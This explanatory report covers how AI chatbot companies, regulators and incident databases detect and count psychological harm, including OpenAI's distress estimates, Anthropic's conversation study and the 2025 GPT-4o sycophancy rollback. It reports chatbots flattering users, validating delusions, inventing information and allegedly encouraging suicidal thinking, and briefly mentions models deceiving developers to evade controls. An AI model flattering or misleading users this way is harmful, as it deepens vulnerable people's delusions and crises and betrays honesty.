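By October 2025, OpenAI was looking for signs of distress in conversations and had begun to count them. It published estimates for three kinds. The last column applies those estimates to 800 million weekly users, the figure Platformer used in its own calculation.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
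| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people show more than one sign, so the rows overlap and can't be added together. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

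Some news reports got the numbers wrong. Arise TV's *OpenAI Reveals 0.07% of ChatGPT Users Show Signs Of Psychosis* applied the 0.07% to psychosis, mania and suicidal thoughts together, and other outlets have also used it for all three categories. The estimate for suicidal planning or intent alone is more than twice as high.

To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to sensitive conversations and to good and bad replies. Outside clinicians reviewed the definitions. The company then estimated how many users and messages in real traffic matched them. It called this an initial analysis and warned that the figures might change materially as its methods improved. It did not publish error rates for the detection, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 560,000 a psychiatrist would consider unwell.

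OpenAI reported that psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed more than 1,800 of its chatbot's responses agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. They were judging the chatbot's replies, so their rate of disagreement is not the error rate of the prevalence estimates. It does suggest some caution about those estimates, because experts who disagree this often about a reply they can read in full may well disagree about the mental state of someone they have never met.

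A weekly figure also doesn't show how long the signs last. The same 560,000 people might appear every week, which would suggest long-lasting illness or entrenched delusions. Or the group might be largely new each week, which would mean that many millions of people have a short episode at some point in the year. To tell these apart, OpenAI would have to follow users over time, at some loss of privacy.

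Little later information is available. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February but gave no new prevalence estimates. If the October rates still held, about 630,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.35 million would fall into each of the other groups. OpenAI has since repeated that its estimates are uncertain and may change significantly, according to an article from the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

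The company also chooses what to publish. Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes Adler's warning that AI companies are more inclined to share analyses that reflect well on them. OpenAI opened its October announcement by reporting a reduction of 65% to 80% in responses that fell short of its standards. The reduction is a welcome change in the chatbot's behaviour, but it does not show that fewer users were in distress.

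### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

Anthropic's researchers, by contrast, looked mainly at how a conversation might affect the user. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 to find out how often a conversation could lead someone to believe false things, or to hand over moral judgements or important personal decisions to the chatbot. They call this "disempowerment potential". The word "potential" matters because a transcript seldom shows what the user went on to believe or do.

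A small model first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each measure, and software grouped similar cases and summarised them without exposing individual chats. The larger model found severe potential to distort beliefs, which includes confirming a delusion or inventing information, in 0.076% of conversations, and severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one in 300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that for a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, these rates would mean about 76,000 and 300,000 conversations respectively.

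Anthropic's 0.076% and OpenAI's 0.07% measure different things, so their closeness is a coincidence. Anthropic counted conversations in which Claude might have distorted someone's beliefs, and OpenAI counted users who showed possible signs of illness. Anthropic's count would exclude a conversation in which a user with psychosis received only sensible replies, but could include one in which a healthy user believed an invented fact. OpenAI's would include the first user and not the second.

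Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential harm had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had confronted supposed conspirators or ended relationships because of it. The true rate is probably higher, because the method only detects users who reveal this in the same conversation. Most of the users it detected still held the belief and expressed no regret.

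The study supports looking at more than one message at a time, because in most of the groups of conversations with distorted beliefs, the problem escalated as the conversation went on. The most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, and outright fabrication was much rarer. Risk also varied by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some kind, compared with under 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use. A company that tracks only an overall average could therefore miss a serious rise in risk in personal conversations, or mistake a surge of new programmers for an improvement in safety.

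The ratings are approximate. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and a "severe" rating counted as within one level if a person would have chosen "moderate". The first filter also discarded about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. Sharma and colleagues present their results as a broad picture and caution against treating them as precise rates.

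### Why most flags would be false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when the signs it detects are rare. Suppose a company checks 100,000 users in a week, and 70 of them (0.07%) show signs of psychosis or mania. The detector has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of the people who show these signs, and a specificity of 99%, meaning it flags only 1% of those who don't.

The detector flags 63 of the 70 people and misses seven. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,930, or about 999 people. Only about 6% of the 1,062 flags are correct. If the company applied the same detector to 800 million users, it would wrongly flag about 8 million people every week.

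The error rates here are invented. OpenAI's system must either make fewer false alarms or correct for them, because a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of users could not have produced an estimate of 0.07% from its raw results. But OpenAI does face the same underlying difficulty. It compares the task to testing for a rare disease and says it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the unsafe conversations.

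Reducing false alarms helps more than finding the last few cases. With a specificity of 99.9%, the detector in the example would wrongly flag about 100 people, and 39% of its flags would be correct. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would add only seven correct flags.

The company may also reduce false flags by acting only on users it flags in two separate weeks. If the signs last and the detector's errors are independent from week to week, 57 of the 70 people remain and the false flags drop from 999 to about ten. But the errors are unlikely to be independent. A novelist writing a paranoid narrator, for example, would probably set off the detector every week until the book was finished.

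How the company should respond to a flag depends on the consequences of being wrong. A slightly gentler reply or a question about sleep would at worst mildly annoy the 999 people flagged wrongly, and it may help the 63 flagged correctly. Declaring an incident is far more disruptive because it takes staff away from other work. A single flag is also weak evidence for declaring one, since it is probably wrong about the user, and even a correct flag does not show that the chatbot contributed to the problem.

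The total number of flags can be more informative than any one of them. Suppose a new model doubles the number of people who show signs, from 70 to 140 in every 100,000. The false flags barely change, so the total rises from 1,062 to about 1,125. With 100,000 users, this 6% rise could easily be chance. With 10 million users, the total would rise from about 106,200 to 112,500, and random variation would typically be a few hundred. The company could then be confident that something had changed, though it still would not know which users were unwell.

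A revised detector, a frightening news story or an influx of new users could have the same effect as a change in the product. Sharma and colleagues could not determine why disempowerment potential increased in more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. It rose sharply around June 2025, shortly after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it kept rising gradually over several months, which a release alone would not explain. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or a different group of people may have begun leaving ratings.

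They had to use rated conversations because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for only a limited time. A company that expects to need such comparisons should prepare for them, for example by running the old version of a detector alongside the new one for a few weeks. OpenAI has warned that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones because its definitions keep changing. Even with a stable measure, someone has to decide in advance how large a rise is too large.

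### Alerts to parents, contacts and the police

A false alarm matters more once the company tells someone else about it. OpenAI can do this in three ways, with different degrees of consent. Parents can link their account to a teenager's. They cannot read the conversations, but OpenAI may notify them by email, text message or phone notification if software and then human reviewers find possible signs of acute distress. Adults can nominate a trusted contact, who has to accept within a week, and either person can end the arrangement later. The third way is a referral to the police, which users do not opt in to.

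In April 2026, OpenAI described how it decides when to notify the police about a user. Software flags an account, and trained reviewers examine the flagged text, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time. They pass the most serious cases on for a fuller investigation with structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

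Human review removes many false alarms before they reach a parent or a police officer, but it also intrudes on users' privacy. In the example above, reviewers who checked every flag would read the conversations of 999 people who did not have the signs to find 63 who did.

A shooting in Canada shows how a company can detect a user's activity and still fail to escalate the case. In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar for "furtherance of violent activities". *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the company considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, decided that the activity did not meet its threshold for doing so, and banned the account. Van Rootselaar opened a second account. In February 2026, at 18, she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British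 Columbia.

The province has since sued OpenAI. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reports the province's allegation that OpenAI's review team recommended a referral and the company's leadership refused. No court has tested this allegation. OpenAI has declined to give the province the chats, so the public cannot judge how close the case came to the threshold. The ban may also have made detection harder, because a new account breaks the history that a longer-term detector relies on, unless the company can link the two accounts.

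OpenAI changed its criteria for referring cases to the police. In a letter to Canada's AI minister that month, it said that a case could now qualify even if the user had not discussed a target, a means or a time, and that it would refer the June 2025 account if it found the account today. Global News asked when the changes had taken effect and received no answer. The minister then asked OpenAI to apply the new criteria to messages it had flagged over the past year, according to The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told him that reassessments were already under way.

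Some critics oppose lower thresholds for reporting users to the police. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argued for greater openness from AI companies instead. One worry is that people tell chatbots things they tell nobody else, and may stop if they think the police could find out. Those who most need help might stop first. A police visit can also be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. In April 2025, the father of Alex Taylor, who had developed delusions about ChatGPT, called the police hoping to get Taylor a psychiatric evaluation. Nolan reports that Taylor died in the encounter.

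The best reply to the privacy objection is that the company already scans the conversations, so ignoring a credible threat would not make them private. This is persuasive for an imminent threat to someone else's life, but much less so for a user with strange ideas about licence plates, because the evidence is weaker and a relative or doctor would usually help more than a police officer. Alerting a contact the user has chosen avoids much of the objection, but OpenAI's version covers only self-harm.

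For now, the companies largely decide these questions themselves. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-policy clinic, argues that the deeper failure at Tumbler Ridge was Parliament's, because there was no clear legal framework for what OpenAI had to do once its systems detected the danger.

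## Whether laws and incident databases count gradual psychological harm

The European Union, California and New York have laws that require some AI companies to report incidents, while Canada does not. Several public databases also collect cases that nobody was required to report. Whether a law or database includes gradual psychological harm depends on how it defines an incident and, for laws, on which products it covers.

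An invented case makes the laws and databases easier to compare. A man talks to a general-purpose assistant most evenings for two months and becomes convinced that a radio presenter is speaking to him in code. The assistant often agrees with him. Doctors then admit him to hospital with delusions. He never mentions suicide, and only his family and his doctors know about the chats.

### The definitions side by side

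*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out a definition for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built from contributors' submissions, and the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository each have their own. Sidhu and colleagues compare these definitions with those in the EU's AI Act and in two US state laws on frontier (most advanced) models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

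| Definition | Wording that matters | Does the man's case count? |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, "AI incident" | An "event, circumstance or series of events" that directly or indirectly leads to harm | Yes, if the chatbot contributed |
| AI Incident Database | An "alleged harm or near harm event" | Yes, once somebody alleges it |
| AIAAIC | A "sudden" event that becomes public | Doubtful |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | An incident or malfunctioning that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health | Probably |
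| SB 53 and RAISE Act, "critical safety incident" | Catastrophic harm, stolen or altered models, loss of control, or deception of the developer | No |

The OECD's definition of an AI incident fits gradual psychological harm best. Perset and Aranda count psychological harm as harm to health. The definition covers harm from the use of an AI system as well as from its malfunction, so an incident can be declared without identifying a faulty message. Perset and Aranda also note that smaller incidents may accumulate into a serious one, and they chose the words "series of events" partly to allow for this.

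The chatbot must still have led to the harm. If that is uncertain, the case may fall under the OECD's separate category of "hazard", which covers events that could plausibly lead to an incident. The man's chats might be a hazard before he goes to hospital and an incident afterwards. But the definition does not oblige anyone to report either. It is meant to help countries use compatible terms, and each jurisdiction can decide what is serious.

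The AI Incident Database requires less proof, since an allegation is enough. Its editors can add a case while a court is still considering what caused the harm, but the entry is then evidence only that someone made the allegation.

The word "sudden" in AIAAIC's definition is more of an obstacle. An editor could treat the hospital admission as the sudden event and the two months of chats as its background. But someone who grows steadily more dependent on a chatbot over a year might never have a comparable crisis. The definition also requires the event to become public, and the man's hospital admission has not.

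### Who has to report, and by when

A definition has legal force only if someone is required to act on it. The next table adds two laws on companion chatbots, California's SB 243 and a New York law that took effect in November 2025.

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Mental harm | Indirect causes | Combining cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | 15 days, or 10 for a death | Yes, in draft guidance | Yes | Mostly unaddressed |
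| AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | 15 days, or 10 for a death | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers, to California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No | In part | No, catastrophic harm must come from a single incident |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large frontier developers, to New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No | As SB 53 | As SB 53 |
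| SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots, to California's Office of Suicide Prevention | Yearly, from July 2027 | Only suicidal thoughts and self-harm | No test of cause | Yearly totals only |
| New York's companion law | Nobody | None | Only suicidal thoughts and self-harm | No test of cause | No reports to combine |

### The EU's two duties

Both European duties rely on the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49) of the AI Act. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) defines serious harm to health broadly. It can include a condition that requires hospital treatment, or a serious psychological disease that impairs significant life activities such as day-to-day functioning. The man's case fits both descriptions. The incident counts as a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. Indirect effects also count, such as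 when a doctor chooses the wrong treatment because an AI system misread a scan.

It is less clear that an "incident or malfunctioning" has occurred at all. The Act doesn't define an incident, but the Commission describes it as an unplanned deviation in a system's performance. A company could therefore argue that its agreeable chatbot was working as designed. The best reply is probably that no company intends its chatbot to confirm delusions, and that the Commission's examples include "unexpected system behaviour". The Commission also excludes harm caused by users' unexpected errors, but includes harm from reasonably foreseeable misuse. After the cases of 2025, a company would find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen long conversations with unwell users.

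The draft leaves open whether a provider may combine many small harms into one serious incident. The Commission does want the scale and scope of the harm to affect the assessment of seriousness, and it seeks to align with the OECD where possible. The Act's closest equivalent to combining harms is "widespread infringement", which can cover one operator breaking EU law in the same way in at least three member states at once. Public health is one of the collective interests this category protects. But the case must already be a serious incident, so the category shortens the reporting deadline to two days without making small harms reportable.

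A more basic limitation is that Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, which would not normally include the man's chatbot. High-risk systems include those used for hiring, education, law enforcement and credit, and safety components of certain regulated products, but not ordinary assistants. Even if a therapy chatbot counted as a high-risk medical device, its provider would not have to report his admission under Article 73, which limits reports about such devices to breaches of fundamental rights. The rules on medical devices cover injuries instead.

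The duty also has almost nothing to apply to yet, because the rules for classifying a system as high-risk have been postponed. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 113*, as amended, the Act has generally applied since 2 August 2026, and Article 73 does not seem to be among the postponed parts.

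The guidance is also unfinished. The Commission was originally due to issue it by August 2025, but in summer 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reported that the final version had not appeared. The passages about hospital treatment and psychological disease that a provider might want to rely on are therefore still in draft.

Article 55 is much more relevant to a product like ChatGPT. It covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are roughly the most capable ones. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), obligations for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Providers must track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay", as act legal quotes the Act, but the Act itself sets no deadline in days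 for these reports.

The code of practice turns that phrase into the deadlines in the table. It is voluntary, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Under the code, serious harm to health may be mental or physical, and a reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough. Signatories should also look for incidents in press reports, social media, research papers and incident databases.

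On this reading, the company should report the man's case within 15 days of becoming aware of it. But nobody has told the company that he is in hospital. If his sister wrote to customer support, as Allan Brooks did about his own experience, the company might count as aware from that day, even if the support team sent her a generic reply. It is harder to say when a company becomes aware of harm that only a search across thousands of conversations would reveal. The Commission's draft guidance does not help, because it expressly excludes general-purpose models.

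Harm may also go unreported when a companion app runs on another company's model. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that Article 55 applies to the provider of a model and not to businesses that deploy it. The app's maker may have two months of alarming conversations and no duty to report them, while the model's provider, which has that duty, may never have seen them.

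The Omnibus did strengthen supervision. The AI Office now has sole responsibility for most AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, which would include ChatGPT. It can order such a company to explain its system and to retain data and documents. Such an order might preserve the conversations leading up to a crisis, if the Office learns of the crisis before the company deletes them.

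The Omnibus also sensibly accounts for infringements that continue or are repeated. The Office normally has five years to impose a penalty, but in these cases the five years start when the infringement stops. There is no obvious equivalent rule for when a continuing harm becomes an incident and a company's 15 days begin.

### Frontier-model laws in California and New York

SB 53 and the RAISE Act would not cover the man's case, however clear the evidence. Under SB 53, a death or bodily injury counts as an incident if it results from a developer losing control of its model, or from someone stealing or tampering with the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. It also counts as an incident if a model deceives its developer to get around controls and this materially increases catastrophic risk. A chatbot that agrees too readily with a user doesn't fit any of these descriptions.

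The remaining category is harm from a catastrophic risk. California defines this as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving certain kinds of conduct, such as expert help with a biological weapon. Fifty-one separate hospital admissions would not qualify, even if the same model contributed to all of them.

An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act tied incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage, a threshold far too high to serve as a warning. Sidhu and colleagues report that the final version, amended in 2026, adopts California's definition instead.

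Legislators wrote these laws for catastrophes, so it would be unfair to fault them for leaving out psychological harm. The laws are easy to mistake for general incident-reporting laws, but Mengesha and colleagues note that they apply to only a handful of developers and do not require public disclosure of the reports. As of May 2026, the researchers knew of no jurisdiction beyond the EU, California and New York that required reports of AI incidents specifically.

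### Companion-chatbot laws and annual counts

SB 243, most of which took effect in January 2026, deals much more directly with conversations. An operator must have a protocol for preventing its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must publish the details on its website. The protocol must include a notice referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must suggest a break at least every three hours. People injured by a violation can sue.

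Starting in July 2027, operators must file annual reports with California's Office of Suicide Prevention. Each report states how many crisis referral notices the operator issued in the previous calendar year and describes its protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. The reports contain no personal information, and the Office will publish the data.

New York's law, which is similar in some respects, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. They must also remind users at the start of a conversation and every three hours that they are not talking to a human. The state's attorney general can seek penalties, but operators do not have to send regular reports to anyone.

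The man in hospital would probably not appear in California's figures, even though his assistant agreed with his delusion for two months. Even if the assistant qualified as a companion chatbot, nothing would have triggered a notice, because he never mentioned suicide or self-harm.

The figures should be more useful for suicidal users, but they will be as hard to interpret as a company's own flags. If an operator issues 40,000 notices in one year and 60,000 the next, it may just have more users or a more sensitive detector, and one person could account for dozens of notices. A fall could mean that the chatbot has become better for its users or worse at recognising distress. To interpret either change, the Office would need to know at least how many people used the service, how many of them received a notice and whether the detector had changed.

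Yearly totals also arrive late. If a new model began to worsen users' crises in January 2027, the state would not receive that year's total until July 2028. An incident report describes a particular case or pattern while the company can still do something about it, and the authority can ask what the company intends to do. A yearly total can reveal a trend or a company with unusual figures, but nobody has to investigate any of the notices it counts.

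State attorneys general have separately proposed that companies notify affected users, as they do after a data breach, but this proposal is not law.

### How databases record the same harm

Public databases can include cases that no law covers. *Incident 1253* in the AI Incident Database is titled "Large-Scale Mental Health Crises Allegedly Associated with ChatGPT Interactions". It concerns OpenAI's weekly estimates of users in distress. Four reports support it: an article in WIRED, OpenAI's own announcement, the New York Times investigation and a later Wall Street Journal article about a lawsuit by Florida's attorney general.

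This entry records an ongoing condition as a single incident dated 27 October 2025, the day OpenAI published its figures. Users had shown these signs long before then, and the estimates do not show how many of them ChatGPT harmed. The entry's title does include the word "allegedly".

Recording disclosures this way means that a company that publishes its estimates may get an entry covering hundreds of thousands of people, while a competitor that measures nothing, or keeps its results private, may get none. As of May 2026, Google had released no comparable figures for Gemini, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Anyone who ranked companies by the size of their entries would be partly ranking them by openness.

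The AI Incident Database has separate entries for individual deaths. Its *Vulnerable chatbot users* page links to Incident 1192, about Adam Raine, and Incident 1190, about Sophie Rottenberg, whose mother wrote an essay about her daughter's conversations with ChatGPT. The entries for Zane Shamblin and Austin Gordon record allegations that ChatGPT encouraged their suicides. Some of these people may also be among the users in Incident 1253.

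The entries are dated inconsistently. Raine's has the date of his death, while Rottenberg's has the date of the essay, which was published months after she died. A chart of incidents by month would therefore mix dates of death with publication dates.

The database groups an incident with one already listed, as a "variant", if the two have the same causes, harms and AI system. A variant does not need outside coverage. If the man's family knew the database existed, they could in principle submit his case as a variant of Incident 1253 without speaking to a journalist.

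The OECD's monitor works mostly without human editors. According to the *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it takes clusters of news articles from a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day. Language models classify each cluster as an incident, a hazard or neither, then write a summary and look for similar entries. The monitor adds articles to an event for up to four days, and later articles are likely to become a separate event.

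Four days may be long enough to capture the news coverage of a car crash. A chatbot case can produce one article when the family speaks out, another when it sues months later and several more during the trial. The monitor's check for similar entries may catch some of these, but one death could still be counted as several incidents.

The OECD monitor's entry *AI Chatbots Linked to Suicides and Mental Health Harms Among U.S. Youth* combines ten articles published over five days in November 2025. They include reports on several lawsuits, two pieces labelled as opinion, an article on age checks and the same fact-check on two local television sites. Another article covers OpenAI's weekly estimates. The model-written explanation for that article treats the estimates as showing a direct or indirect causal link between ChatGPT and the harm, although they don't show one. The OECD warns that the monitor's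 entries do not represent its official views.

The OECD's incident monitor can also record a research paper as an incident. Its entry *Stanford Study Finds AI Chatbots Encouraged Self-Harm and Reinforced Delusions* covers the chat-log study by Moore and colleagues, and counts 19 people's experiences, spread over many months, as one incident. Some of the 19 had already appeared in the press, so the monitor may include them twice.

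### What this does to the counts

Mengesha and colleagues tried to measure how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when American users sought support. They began by searching both databases for matching entries from 2024 and 2025.

In the AI Incident Database, a language model found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Of the 12, six concerned individual people, three described safety tests, and three were broader accounts of a problem. When the researchers estimated the number of harms behind each entry, the total rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all the increase came from two entries, one based on OpenAI's disclosure and the other on an assessment of harmful chatbot characters.

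The OECD monitor had eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Most of the nearly tenfold increase in raw entries came from repetition and commentary.

The researchers made their own estimate of the number of such conversations, using OpenAI's published rates and estimates of how many Americans use chatbots. Conversations in which users sought this kind of support rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Those with a harmful or inadequate reply rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share of the total fell from about 60% to 33%.

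These estimates depend on strong assumptions. Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbot and took the quality of replies from conversations that OpenAI had described as challenging, so the totals are probably too high. They estimated a 58.6% probability that use was growing while the rate of harm fell, and a 9.8% probability that the rate was rising. The remaining 31.6% had no clear classification. Even a rough estimate of this kind is more informative than the number of database entries, because it helps distinguish a rise in harm caused by a more dangerous product from one caused by wider use.

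The databases are useful for learning what can go wrong, and their counts give a minimum for some harms, but they are least reliable for slow and private ones. According to Mengesha and colleagues, a case becomes an entry only if someone notices the harm, connects it to an AI system, records it and tells others, and the database then picks it up and accepts it as within scope. Shocking events involving English-speaking victims who are willing to talk publicly are the most likely to become entries.

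The case of the man in hospital could be lost at almost any of these stages. His doctors may not ask about chatbots. If they do, their notes are confidential, and his family may not want anyone to find out. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that surveys and data from the companies are needed for harms this private.

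## How press reports and lawsuits came to trigger the response

A company that isn't looking for this kind of harm, and isn't legally required to report it, will probably first hear of a case like the hospital patient's from a relative, a reporter or a lawyer. That is largely what happened at OpenAI in 2025. In the same months, the company responded very differently to another problem, a fault in ChatGPT's tone that any user could see.

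### Strange emails and a flattering update

In March 2025, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received many puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the messages to a few colleagues and asked them to look into them, according to The New York Times. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the newspaper that this put the new behaviour "on our radar".

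That month, OpenAI and MIT also published their finding that the heaviest users had the worst outcomes on average. The safety researchers suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions, but the idea made no progress for months. The researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team, and three employees told The New York Times that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough.

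Meanwhile, OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It tested several versions on small groups of users, and one known internally as HH did best. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt wrong. It flattered users and pushed too hard to keep the conversation going. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

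OpenAI's own review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives a slightly different account. It acknowledges that some expert testers found the model's behaviour "slightly off", but says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests. Either way, OpenAI had no sycophancy test that a model had to pass before release. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that, ten days before the update came out, the company had dropped mass manipulation from the risks it assesses before deployment. OpenAI released the update because it gave more weight to good numbers than to the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

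The update reached all users on Friday 25 April, and complaints began immediately. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday, it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Staff also gathered in an improvised war room that day to find the cause, and they concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that week, and the full review followed on 2 May. In a blog post, Willison (2025), a software developer, compared the review to a good outage postmortem.

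This looked like the response to a declared incident, whatever OpenAI called it internally. Staff from several teams worked on a fix with a deadline of hours, contained the fault before they fully understood it, and reviewed what had gone wrong.

The rollback only partly contained the problem. It restored a version from late March, which OpenAI described as more balanced. Altman had just posted that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and The New York Times reports that the restored version was one of them. According to the newspaper, OpenAI did not want to go back to an older version because the late March one was better at maths, science and coding. Allan Brooks's three weeks of delusion came in May, after the rollback.

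The review named mental health and emotional over-reliance among the risks of a sycophantic model, and VentureBeat (2025) had already mentioned reports that the update supported delusions. OpenAI listed improvements to testing, launch decisions and communication with users, but did not include a search for people the update might already have harmed, a routine step after a security breach.

### Reports of harm from May to October

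Two days after the review, Rolling Stone published *People Are Losing Loved Ones to AI-Fueled Spiritual Fantasies* (Klee, 2025). The article described self-styled prophets who believed they had "awakened" chatbots and learned the secrets of the universe. The New York Times (2025) published an investigation of chatbot delusions on 13 June. As more reports appeared, OpenAI gave journalists the same prepared statement for over a month, according to Landymore's *Delusional Thinking*.

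OpenAI was also working on the problem internally. In June, Johannes Heidecke gave a presentation to colleagues about making ChatGPT safer for vulnerable users, and some responded with stories about their own relatives and friends. On 4 August, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) publicly acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, though it called such cases rare. OpenAI introduced break reminders the same day, about four months after the researchers had proposed them. Later that month, GPT-5 became the default model. It validated users less and was more likely to challenge delusional ideas.

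On 26 August, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco over the death of their son Adam, who died by suicide on 11 April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The family's law firm, Edelson PC (2026), says the complaint alleges that GPT-4o made him psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Fortune (2025) reports a further allegation that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations were but did not end them. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Adam died two weeks before the April update, so the version that OpenAI quickly withdrew cannot have contributed.

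OpenAI published a post about people in crisis on the day of the filing, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) noted. In the post, OpenAI admitted that safeguards can weaken in long conversations. It also promised parental controls, which arrived in September, and raised the idea of a trusted contact, which arrived in 2026. OpenAI published its first prevalence estimates on 27 October, 62 days after the suit.

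OpenAI was also under pressure in the other direction. Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold and that they had lost a friend. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange", which alerted the whole company to an urgent problem, in this case a commercial one: competition. He told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and an attached memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

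### Character.AI

Character.AI was sued over a user's death in October 2024, ten months before OpenAI was. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, had died by suicide that February after long use of the company's companion chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, with claims including negligence, product liability and wrongful death.

Character.AI announced new safety measures on the day Garcia filed her lawsuit, including stronger protections for minors and a notice after an hour of use. A year later, in October 2025, it announced a much bigger change. It would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by late November. Its reasons included news reports and questions from regulators. More families had sued by then, and in September the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, had ordered seven companies, including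 Character.AI and OpenAI, to explain how they assess chatbots' effects on children. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms.

| Problem | First known signal | Outside trigger | Company action | Days from signal | Days from trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery by ChatGPT | Testers' doubts before the April 2025 release | Users' complaints from 25 April | New instructions on 27 April, rollback from 28 April | Over 3 | 2 to 3 |
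| Delusion and dependence among ChatGPT users | Emails to executives, March 2025 | Rolling Stone, 4 May; The New York Times, 13 June | Public admission and break reminders, 4 August | 126 to 156 | 92 and 52 |
| Suicidal crisis in long ChatGPT conversations | Automatic detection of serious conversations (alleged), by 11 April 2025 | Raine suit, 26 August | Public admission, 26 August; parental controls, September | At least 137 | 0 for the admission, up to 35 for the controls |
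| Harm to minors on Character.AI | Setzer's death, 28 February 2024 | Garcia suit, 22 October 2024 | First safety measures, 22 October 2024 | 237 | 0 |
| Harm to minors on Character.AI | As above | The same suit, then further suits and regulators' questions | End of open-ended chat for minors, announced 29 October 2025 | 609 | 372 from the Garcia suit |

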